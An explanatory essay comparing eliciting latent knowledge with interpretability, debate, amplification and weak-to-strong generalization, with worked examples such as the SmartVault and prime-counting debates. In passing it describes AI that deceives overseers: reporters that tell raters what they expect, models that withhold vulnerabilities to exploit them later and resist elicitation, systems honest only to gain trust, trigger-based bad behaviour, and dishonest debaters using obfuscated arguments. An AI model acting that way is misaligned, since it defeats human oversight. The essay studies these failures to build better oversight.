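# How eliciting latent knowledge relates to interpretability, debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization

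## What does ELK ask for, and how do the other four programmes differ in kind?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the report. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate or compare outputs and then reinforcing the ones the raters prefer. This depends on raters being able to tell a good output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether that code is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The model may well have the relevant information, but it is hard to get the model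 to report it.

Several lines of research start from this gap. Debate and amplification date from 2018. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named ELK and first described it in full in 2021, and work on weak-to-strong generalization followed in 2023. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, is older and has many other uses.

### The vault and the camera

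Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to guard a diamond. At the AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video rates well. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters go by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera therefore gets the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast the footage after a swap without representing the swap somewhere in its computation, and in that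 sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

The obvious remedy is to question the predictor, so Christiano and colleagues attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope that it also answers truthfully on the rest. Two different reporters would do perfectly in that training. A direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the world. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and describes its location in words a person would use, such as "inside a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers wherever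 people label correctly, so training on those labels cannot favour either. Their answers differ when a plan is good enough to fool the viewer, because the human simulator then wrongly reports that the diamond is safe.

Researchers still use this pair of terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, starts from the same distinction and proposes training a language model under many grades of oversight to draw out its idea of a perfect evaluator. ELK now also refers to a more adversarial case. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) define it as extracting information from a model that is misaligned and knows more than its overseer. Their example is a model that scans code for vulnerabilities and withholds what it finds in order to exploit it later. To study such cases, they trained models that hold back an answer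 when they think the overseer doesn't know it, resist attempts to draw it out, and keep the ability they are hiding. The 2021 vault example doesn't assume such a motive, since training could produce a human simulator just because it fits the labels.

### What would count as a solution

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works whatever computation the predictor uses. They look for one on paper, through a game in which a builder proposes a strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be plausible but need not be likely. In their usual test case, the predictor and the person both make inferences using Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), and the two nets contain different variables. They grant that a real model would be far messier, but if a predictor might work this way, the builder must replace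 any strategy that fails in this case.

The breaker must also describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong, typically because it predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they consider only clear cases. They include a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original, but set aside one who replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. They suspect that this "narrow" version of ELK would be enough for deploying powerful AI safely, because people who are kept safe can work out the harder questions later.

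The main reason to require a worst-case solution is the fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could soon fail on more capable AI, with little warning and little time to find another. Focusing on the worst case is also practical, because a researcher can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. However, the standard rules out methods that might work on every system anyone ever builds, and no number of successful experiments can show that a method meets it. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

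ELK also requires solutions to be competitive. Compared with a model trained for some task without regard to honesty, a solution must produce a model that does the same task about as well, runs about as fast, needs only slightly more training computation, and never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation needed for the original model. If plans that nobody understands turn out to be very effective, someone will have strong incentives to build systems that make them, and an honest version at ten times the price may not dissuade anybody. The competitiveness requirement also limits how much AI help people can use when they label scenes.

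### The other four programmes

Interpretability researchers examine a trained network to learn how it computes its outputs and what intermediate quantities it represents. In the vault example, they would look for a neuron or pattern of activity that tracks the diamond, and read the answer there instead of training the model to give it. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach very closely related to their own.

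Amplification answers a hard question by having an overseer split it into easier ones and delegate those to AI assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a scheme in which the assistants are copies of the model being trained, and the model learns to predict the answer that the overseer and the copies reach together. As the model improves, so do its copies, which gives it better answers to learn from.

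Debate trains AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, rewarding each system only for winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which system gave the most useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

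Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. To study this, they have a small model label a dataset, fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, and compare the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. The small model stands in for people and the large one for a future system that knows more than they do.

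ELK is a problem with a standard for what counts as solving it. Debate, amplification and interpretability are methods or families of methods, and weak-to-strong generalization is an effect together with an experimental set-up for measuring it. We can therefore ask whether debate would solve ELK, which has an answer at least in principle, but not whether debate is better than ELK. Burns and colleagues likewise describe their set-up as a general way to study problems like ELK empirically. The difference also affects how to weigh evidence. An experiment in which a strong student beats its weak supervisor does not settle whether ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a counterexample on paper does not show how often a method would fail on the models people actually train.

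Christiano and colleagues wrote that people who expect alignment to go well in practice tend to believe one of two things. Some believe that ELK will turn out to be easy, either because models trained on easy questions will go on to answer hard ones honestly or because something like interpretability will solve it. Others accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems but think that debate and similar techniques will be enough for weaker ones, which can then help with the rest. Both beliefs are defensible, but ARC wanted a solution that would work even if both were false.

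### What each programme acts on

To compare the programmes with a made-up example, suppose the SmartVault's predictor produces 1,000 scenes, and for each one the reporter has to output whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

- An unaided person can judge 700 of the scenes correctly from the video and the actions.
- In 200 more, the camera shows the diamond in place although it is gone. An unaided person would be fooled, but a person with AI assistants to take the plan apart would find the theft.
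- In the last 100, the camera again shows a diamond that is gone, and nobody can discover this within the budget that competitiveness allows, even with assistants.

Suppose also that the predictor is right about all 1,000 scenes. The goal of ELK is only to report what the predictor knows, so a direct translator would pass on any mistakes the predictor made. A human simulator can imitate a person with or without assistants, so with the direct translator there are three reporters to consider.

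| Reporter | 700 scenes, unaided person can judge | 200 scenes, AI help needed | 100 scenes, nobody can judge within budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | correct | "gone", correct | "gone", correct | 1,000 |
| Simulator of an unaided human | correct | "still there", wrong | "still there", wrong | 700 |
| Simulator of an aided human | correct | "gone", correct | "still there", wrong | 900 |

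Training on the 700 easy scenes gives no reason to favour one of these reporters over another, because all of them answer correctly on every scene. Amplification and debate, if they work, supply correct labels for the 200 scenes that humans need help to judge, and the simulator of an unaided human gets those 200 wrong in training. The direct translator and the simulator of an aided human are still both right on all 900 scenes, which is roughly why Christiano and colleagues doubt that better labels can be enough.

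Since the labels can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, training needs some other way to favour the translator. One candidate is a regularizer, a term added to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues try several, including a penalty on complexity, which favours the translator only while it is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator only has to specify how each human concept is represented in the predictor. But the translator's size depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms or fields, the translation from those to "diamond" may be very long, and it can get longer as predictors grow, while the simulator stays as big as a human's model of the world. Past some point the penalty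 favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues also find counterexamples to their other regularizers, though they thought some, such as penalizing computation time, were more promising.

Weak-to-strong generalization also concerns which solution training prefers. Burns and colleagues make the same distinction: scalable oversight, their term for methods like debate and amplification, improves human supervision, whereas they want models that generalize beyond it. In ELK's vault example, people label only the scenes they are sure of, but in the main weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor labels everything and makes mistakes. If an unaided person labelled all 1,000 vault scenes this way, 300 labels would be wrong. The simulator of that person would fit every label, while training would penalize the direct translator for answering correctly on those 300 scenes. In this respect, honest answers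 are at a greater disadvantage in the experiments than in ELK's starting setup, where Christiano and colleagues assume error-free labels because they expect labelling errors to be the more manageable problem. Burns and colleagues also describe a variant with reliable labels on easy examples and none on hard ones, which is much closer to the vault example.

Interpretability works on the model's internals. It needs no labels for the last 100 scenes if researchers can find where the predictor represents the diamond and be confident they have found the right representation. They cannot use the first 700 scenes to tell it apart from a quantity that tracks what a viewer would believe, because the two look the same on those scenes.

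These categories overlap somewhat. Some of the regularizers that Christiano and colleagues consider depend on which parts of the predictor the reporter reads, so they also use the predictor's internals. And an interpretability method that chooses between two interpretations of a network needs some basis for preferring one, much as a regularizer does.

The 100 scenes missed out of 1,000 in the bottom row of the table matter more than they might on a fixed set of scenes, because the SmartVault searches for plans that rate well. If the ratings depend on answers from the simulator of an aided human, a theft that nobody can detect rates as highly as a diamond kept safe. Nothing then steers the search away from scenes like those 100, and it is pushed towards them wherever fooling people is easier than guarding the diamond.

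## How does amplification extend a human overseer's knowledge?

In the vault example, amplification is meant to supply correct labels for the 200 scenes where only a person with AI assistants would find the theft. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The basic scheme, which it calls imitative amplification, repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

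### One round, and a small example

In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, a round of training has four steps:

1. The overseer receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it, and the overseer uses the answer to choose the next subquestion. This happens a fixed number of times.
3. The overseer combines what the copies said into an answer to the original question.
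4. The model trains on the original question and the final answer, and so learns to give that answer directly.

To save the overseer's time, a second model learns to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and generates the data for the fourth step. It needs far fewer examples than the main model would, because it only has to learn those two tasks.

One of the test tasks shows how this builds up. Suppose a list sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The question is where you end up after 13 moves from 1. The overseer can look up only a few single moves per question.

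- At first the model answers at random and is no help. The overseer can still do three moves by looking them up, which lead from 1 to 7, and the model learns to answer three-move questions.
- For six moves, the overseer asks the model where three moves from 1 lead (7) and then where three moves from 7 lead (4). The model learns to answer six-move questions in one go.
- For 13 moves, the overseer asks where six moves from 1 lead (4), asks where six moves from 4 lead (2), and looks up the last move, which gives 7.

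The overseer only asks two subquestions and looks up a move, but the number of moves the model can handle roughly doubles at each level. Five levels are enough for 63 moves. Errors can build up in the same way. If the model gets 99% of six-move questions right and its errors are independent, an overseer who relies on two of its answers will be right about 98% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a small loss of this kind between levels.

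If amplification works, the trained model approximates the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer would give. The model doesn't have to reason as that team would, because the decomposition only produces training data. It may instead find a shortcut that handles the whole problem at once.

A list of moves has correct answers that a computer can check. Amplification is meant for questions without such answers, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two public transit designs. The overseer might ask the model to compare the costs, usefulness and risks of each design, and the model's training would include questions that split these further, into parts such as construction costs and waiting times. Somebody then has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth. Nothing outside the process defines a good answer, so the model has to learn the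 overseer's values from how the overseer combines the parts.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on five small algorithmic tasks. A hand-written program stood in for the human overseer. The table shows how many times they consulted this program in each task.

| Task | Question | Calls to the program |
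|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 moves? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |

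For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because it had to produce its own answers to learn from. It wasn't expected to outperform direct training, since it is meant to work without correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used the thousands of example decompositions in the table.

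The result is decent evidence that the loop can be stable. Training could easily have failed, because the model learns from a target that keeps changing and depends on the model's own earlier mistakes. But the experiments don't test whether people can split up real problems, as Christiano and colleagues point out. They used a program that could always split a question correctly and always got the right answer when it looked up a basic fact. They also picked the training questions so that every subquestion the program might ask would come up often enough for the model to learn it. With a realistic task, the designer would have to arrange that without knowing in advance which subquestions people will need.

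They expected that imitating a real overseer might require a high-quality language model. That is much less of an obstacle now than in 2018, but even an accurate imitation of a person's decompositions is only as useful as the decompositions themselves.

### Informed oversight

Even if amplification makes the overseer more capable than the model, the overseer may not know everything the model knows. Suppose a model writes a short story and copies the plot from an obscure novel. An overseer who is a better writer and critic than the model could still give the story a high rating, because finding the source would require searching through every book in the model's training data. The model "knows" where the plot came from, and that fact should change the rating.

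Informed oversight is the problem of ensuring that an overseer can work out whatever the system knows about how good its proposed action is. An overseer who can't do this has two bad options. One is to reward actions that merely look good, which encourages plagiarism and, in the vault, fake diamonds. The other is to reward only benefits the overseer can foresee unaided. The system then has no incentive to use the rest of its knowledge for the overseer, and a less carefully trained system will probably outcompete it.

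A short LessWrong page on the problem of *informed oversight* discusses showing the overseer the system's thought processes along with its action. The overseer could then use all the information the system had and give a rating that the system itself could not improve on. But this works only if the overseer understands something about how the system thinks, and the goal is a solution that assumes very little about that. ELK's worst-case standard later included much the same requirement.

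Amplification does not automatically solve this, even though the assistants are copies of the model being overseen. The copies have learned to answer as the amplified overseer would, so if no overseer ever found out about the copied plot, nothing in training taught them to mention it. They could be in the position of the human simulator, which has access to the relevant fact but answers without it. The same difficulty applies to a fuller scheme in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, where Amp(M) also oversees M from time to time as M changes. How much that oversight catches depends on how much of M's knowledge reaches Amp(M).

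### Ascription universality

In 2019 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind both amplification and ELK, tried to define an overseer that knows at least as much as the computation it oversees. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if, roughly, its answers are at least as well informed as any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to a computation slightly less powerful than the system.

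The definition uses the word "ascribe" because most computations don't produce explicit statements of belief, though we can sometimes infer beliefs from what they do. If a chess program makes a certain move, and we assume it is trying to win, we can work out what it must "believe" about the position. If a program's output would have been different had some fact been different, we can say that the program knows the fact. Christiano allows any reasonable method of inferring beliefs, as long as the method doesn't do the hard work itself. He admits that "reasonable" is the vaguest part of the definition.

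He then has to say what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. Being more accurate on every question is too much to ask, because even a person who learns something true will usually shift the wrong way on a few other questions. So he defines it from the point of view of an outside observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ the overseer's, and E₂ those ascribed to the computation. The overseer's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

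E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

If the overseer is universal, then whatever the observer learns about what the overseer and the predictor believe, her best estimate of X is the estimate she expects the overseer to give. Suppose the amplified overseer gives a 95% chance that the diamond is on its pedestal, and someone who has studied the predictor ascribes to it a belief of 2%. If hearing about the 2% makes the observer trust the 95% any less, the predictor knew something the overseer had missed, and the overseer isn't universal.

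A universal overseer would already have the knowledge that ELK tries to elicit. In the 100 vault scenes where even an aided person fails to find the theft, the predictor represents the swap, so a reasonable method would ascribe to it the belief that the diamond is gone. By the definition of universality, we would trust the overseer's answer over that belief, so we'd expect the overseer to have taken the swap into account. We could then label the scenes by asking the overseer. A reporter that learned only to imitate this overseer would also be safe to use, because the overseer would know about every theft that the predictor represents. The extra computation would be acceptable too, since Christiano wants the overseer to need only slightly more than the system it oversees.

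The argument also applies to training. If the overseer rewards each action according to the value it expects from that action, and the model picks the action with the highest reward, then the overseer thinks that action is the best one available. Because we trust the overseer's beliefs over the model's and our own, we have to agree. But the argument covers only what the model knows now. A model might behave well until it sees some rare signal and then behave badly, and during training it can hardly be said to "know" about the later bad behaviour.

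### Can people and assistants reach everything a model knows?

All this depends on such an overseer being possible, and *Towards formalizing universality* raises doubts about that. Christiano considers an idealized overseer, such as a huge tree of people who pass subquestions to one another with perfect optimization at each step, and practical versions that use real trained models. He thinks none of his practical suggestions are plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

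Even in the idealized tree, strange or very complicated inputs could make the people behave badly, so Christiano would restrict each person to a small range of inputs. But a person who sees only small inputs can't use knowledge that requires a larger context, and the definition requires the overseer to know everything the observer knows. Christiano hopes a better definition would drop this requirement. He suspects it would need an account of justified belief, which philosophers have long tried to give without getting as far as he would need.

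A commenter on the post raised a different objection: if an agent isn't perfectly rational, its behaviour doesn't determine what it believes, so we end up choosing its beliefs for it. Christiano's definition doesn't require a single correct set of beliefs, because the overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable set. When another commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition, Christiano replied that we could ascribe any fixed beliefs we like to it without making it harder to beat. A computation is hard to beat because of the work it does to get things right. This partly answers the objection, but it makes the definition depend even more on what counts as "reasonable".

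The more basic worry is that some knowledge can't be split into steps a person could follow. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill but be unable to explain the judgment. All of a neural network's knowledge could be like that, with good predictions coming from millions of small regularities that mean little individually. If so, adding people and subquestions may not help.

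Christiano and colleagues gave a partial reply in 2018. They agreed that solving a problem in pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole, but argued that amplification doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from their combined work, and the next round starts from a better model. The copies can also work one after another. Human organizations often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage, which the copies do not. This is a fair reason to expect amplification to improve a model, but it is weaker support for universality, which requires the overseer to match everything the model has learned. The process could keep improving the model without ever meeting that requirement.

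The 2019 reply is that an overseer can learn to trust reasoning it can't follow. It can ask, as a subquestion, whether the method has been right in the past. Christiano's example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large grid of numbers subject to mathematical constraints and reading off one entry. The other entries also stand for facts about the world, but nobody has labelled them. There may be an argument for why the method works, but it could be much longer than the program and much harder to find.

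It is easy to check the program's forecasts against past prices, but harder to work out what the other entries refer to and whether to believe them. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner would find the right interpretation because it explains both why the grid obeys constraints that fit what we already know and why the forecasts come true. A single explanation of both should be simpler, and so more probable, than two separate ones. He calls this speculative and says he is much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about systems that reason their way to better methods.

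Like the unlabelled entries, the diamond's location has no label to check against. We can check the predictor's forecasts of the footage, but their accuracy doesn't show which part of the predictor represents the diamond. Simplicity may not pick out the right part either, just as a penalty on complexity can end up favouring the human simulator. In their 2021 ELK report, Christiano and colleagues left open whether groups of people could learn everything that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can learn, though for their worst-case analysis they assumed that this might require far too many resources. A good record is also poor evidence about a system that tells the truth to gain trust it plans to exploit later. To catch such a system, the overseer would have to know about its plan, which doesn't show in any of its answers.

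## Does debate make an AI reveal what it knows?

With amplification, the overseer may miss a copied plot because they never think to ask about it. Debate has a second AI system look for such problems, and that system wins by exposing flaws in the first one's answer. In the vault example, one debater might claim that the diamond is still on its pedestal, and the other might reply that the plan slides a screen in front of the camera halfway through.

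Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them thinks no further statement would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she would have lost, because Bob had already beaten her original answer. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else relevant to the question. The judge can treat that line as evidence about the rest only if both debaters choose their strongest points.

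Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither is required to lie, and both may choose the same one. After training, users can take the answer without running the debate. The hope is that training settles into an equilibrium, where neither debater could win more often by changing its strategy, and that both then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) explains more carefully that a model has reason to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and convincingly refute it. The judge must therefore be able to follow the refutation.

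### How a short debate can settle a long question

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system gives the judge an answer and evidence for it, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check (the class NP). Adding an opponent who attacks the evidence lets the judge handle still harder problems, as does each further exchange.

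If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems are thought to be far too hard for the judge to solve or even check alone.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven.

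- Bob asks her to split the total. She says there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half.
- She now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second of these ranges.
- She claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob challenges the last pair.
- She has to say which of the two is prime, and picks 15. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

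The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so about 30 rounds are enough for a billion numbers. Alice can't avoid being caught by lying about the halves, because if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too.

Amplification can in theory reach the same complexity class as debate, but a person, or a model of a person, has to think of the subquestions. In debate, Bob looks for the weak point, and he may be much better at finding it than any human.

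The only experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels, and then let an honest player and a liar take turns choosing which pixels to show it. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could instead win if the judge made any mistake, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

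This shows that having to commit to a story makes lying harder. However, neither player could lie about the pixels, and both could search through possible moves with full access to the judge. In human debates, there is no guarantee that the evidence is accurate.

### What the judge's verdict rewards

ELK aims to get a model to report what it represents internally, but the basic debate game doesn't inspect what either debater represents. If both debaters are copies of a model that knows about the theft, the game elicits that knowledge only when revealing it wins the debate.

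In the 200 vault scenes where a person with help can find the theft, the true answer probably wins. A debater who says "still there" would lose to one who points out the screen, so both learn to say "gone". In the 100 scenes where nobody can find the theft within the budget, the judge sees a diamond and no argument will change her mind. Both debaters then do best by saying "still there", so they never debate the theft. These are the same answers that a simulator of an aided human would give.

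Irving and colleagues consider letting each debater see the other's internal activations. They expect this would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover but not necessarily to refute, because the debater who discovers it must still convince the judge.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example above, Bob knew how many primes were in each half. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to challenge.

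Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could build long arguments containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. This became a serious problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They had already dealt with several simpler tricks. For instance, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them. A rule called cross-examination countered this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment of the statement, which didn't know how the debate had continued.

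The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which one without factoring the number. If she guesses, the dishonest debater splits that range in two, and she faces the same problem again.

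The judge sees much the same thing whether a long argument is sound or flawed. Suppose an honest and a dishonest argument each have a million steps, the dishonest one has a single false step, and the judge can check only 100 steps, chosen at random. She would find the false step in about one debate in 10,000. In the other debates, every step she checks is correct, one debater says the argument is reliable, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere.

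Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA case would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one therefore means little. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they found a general way to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if his answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and implies his answer, then supports the claim in the same way, and so on. Before long he has either reached something true or collected enough plausible false assumptions to defend almost anything.

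A judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest argument trees, one with about 30 claims and the other with more than 20, and much of each was still unexpanded. In one of them, the largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence in a claim. To pick the right side, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

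As a result, Barnes and Christiano came to expect much less of debate. They had hoped that debaters could guide a judge through arguments far too long to write out. They now thought we could trust an argument only if it was short enough, or robust enough to a few errors, that checking random steps would show whether the argument was bad. Like the doctor who can't explain a diagnosis, an expert may be 90% confident in a conclusion but unable to write down an argument that a layperson could check. Written without the expert's own concepts, the argument may be so long that even the expert couldn't find a mistake in it.

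### Paying for the whole argument

One reply is to stop relying on debaters to work through an argument nobody has written out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest debater can always win using polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. The 2018 scheme handled these badly because a dishonest debater could choose "random" events that were each plausible but almost impossible together.

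The drawback is that the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For a large change to a piece of software, they would have to write documentation that addressed every plausible criticism in advance. A debate that narrows down could instead end with one question that the judge could look up, such as which version of a library the company runs.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the full version may be out of reach. An AI system's reasoning may be short, while the version that people can check is longer by some polynomial factor. If that version were the square of the original length, 10,000 steps of reasoning would become 100 million steps for the debater to write out. Breaking the argument into parts and exploring only some of them avoids writing out every step, but makes obfuscation possible again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026)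 removes the second debater and studies similar guarantees for a single system that has to prove its claims to a judge.

### Betting on where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to breaking arguments into parts but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each answer is. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Human judgment decides the subclaims at the bottom level. Alice gets a small reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, and after that she gets more only by predicting the direction of his errors.

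Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. He can still be sure that her conclusion is false, because he also says that one of the ten subclaims must be false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, the error falls to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

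Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. He gets them by playing against her strategy many times and adjusting his estimates whenever she beats them. Alice's average payoff is then at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where d is the number of levels in the argument, η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An Alice who answers every question honestly can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computation Bob uses. If she is right on only 60% of questions, she can earn no more than 60% of that amount plus the margin, so her score reveals whether training has worked.

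The guarantee for an honest Alice has two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, which is how Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize knowing the answer. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ times ε of being wrong.

Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, we would have to overturn ten of the 40, or a quarter of them. If we choose those ten at random, each study has a 25% chance of being overturned while the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If ten out of ten studies agreed, we would have to overturn half of them, and ρ would be 2. A proof in which all ten steps must hold is much more fragile. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 10% chance of error but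 the conclusion is certain to be false, so ρ is 10.

These differences grow quickly with the number of levels. In an argument with five levels, the honest payoff is at least 1/64 in the stable case, where ρ is 2, but may be as low as one millionth in the fragile case, where ρ is 10. Bob's margin has to be small compared with that payoff, and the proven bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the margin. Even a margin equal to the payoff would contribute a factor of about 4,000 in the stable case and a trillion in the fragile one.

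An unstable argument can't help a dishonest Alice, because the upper limit on her payoff applies whether or not her argument is stable. But an honest Alice may lose if every argument she can give is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to be safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should in any case distrust conclusions that depend on many imprecise judgments all being exactly right. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability led to a mistake in its main theorem, and three people who later became co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

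Barnes wasn't persuaded that this changes much for debate in practice. In a comment on the forum post presenting the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she praised the technical work but pointed out that the original problem was to tell sound long arguments from unsound ones. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to avoid being fooled without also ignoring honest arguments that look obfuscated.

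That seems to describe correctly what remains open, though a proof that an estimator can defend itself with little computation is still valuable. The protocol's usefulness depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments for what they know. Barnes suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by looking for more independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that would show when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. She wrote that even this wouldn't amount to full ELK, because models may know things that they can't support with an argument people can understand.

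### Experiments with human and model judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Khan et al. (2024) used language models of different strengths as the experts. Kenton et al. (2024) replaced the human judges with weak language models and tried a wide range of tasks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarizes these three studies as finding that judges were less accurate with such a consultant than with a debate. Many of the judges' mistakes in the 2023 study came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can expose.

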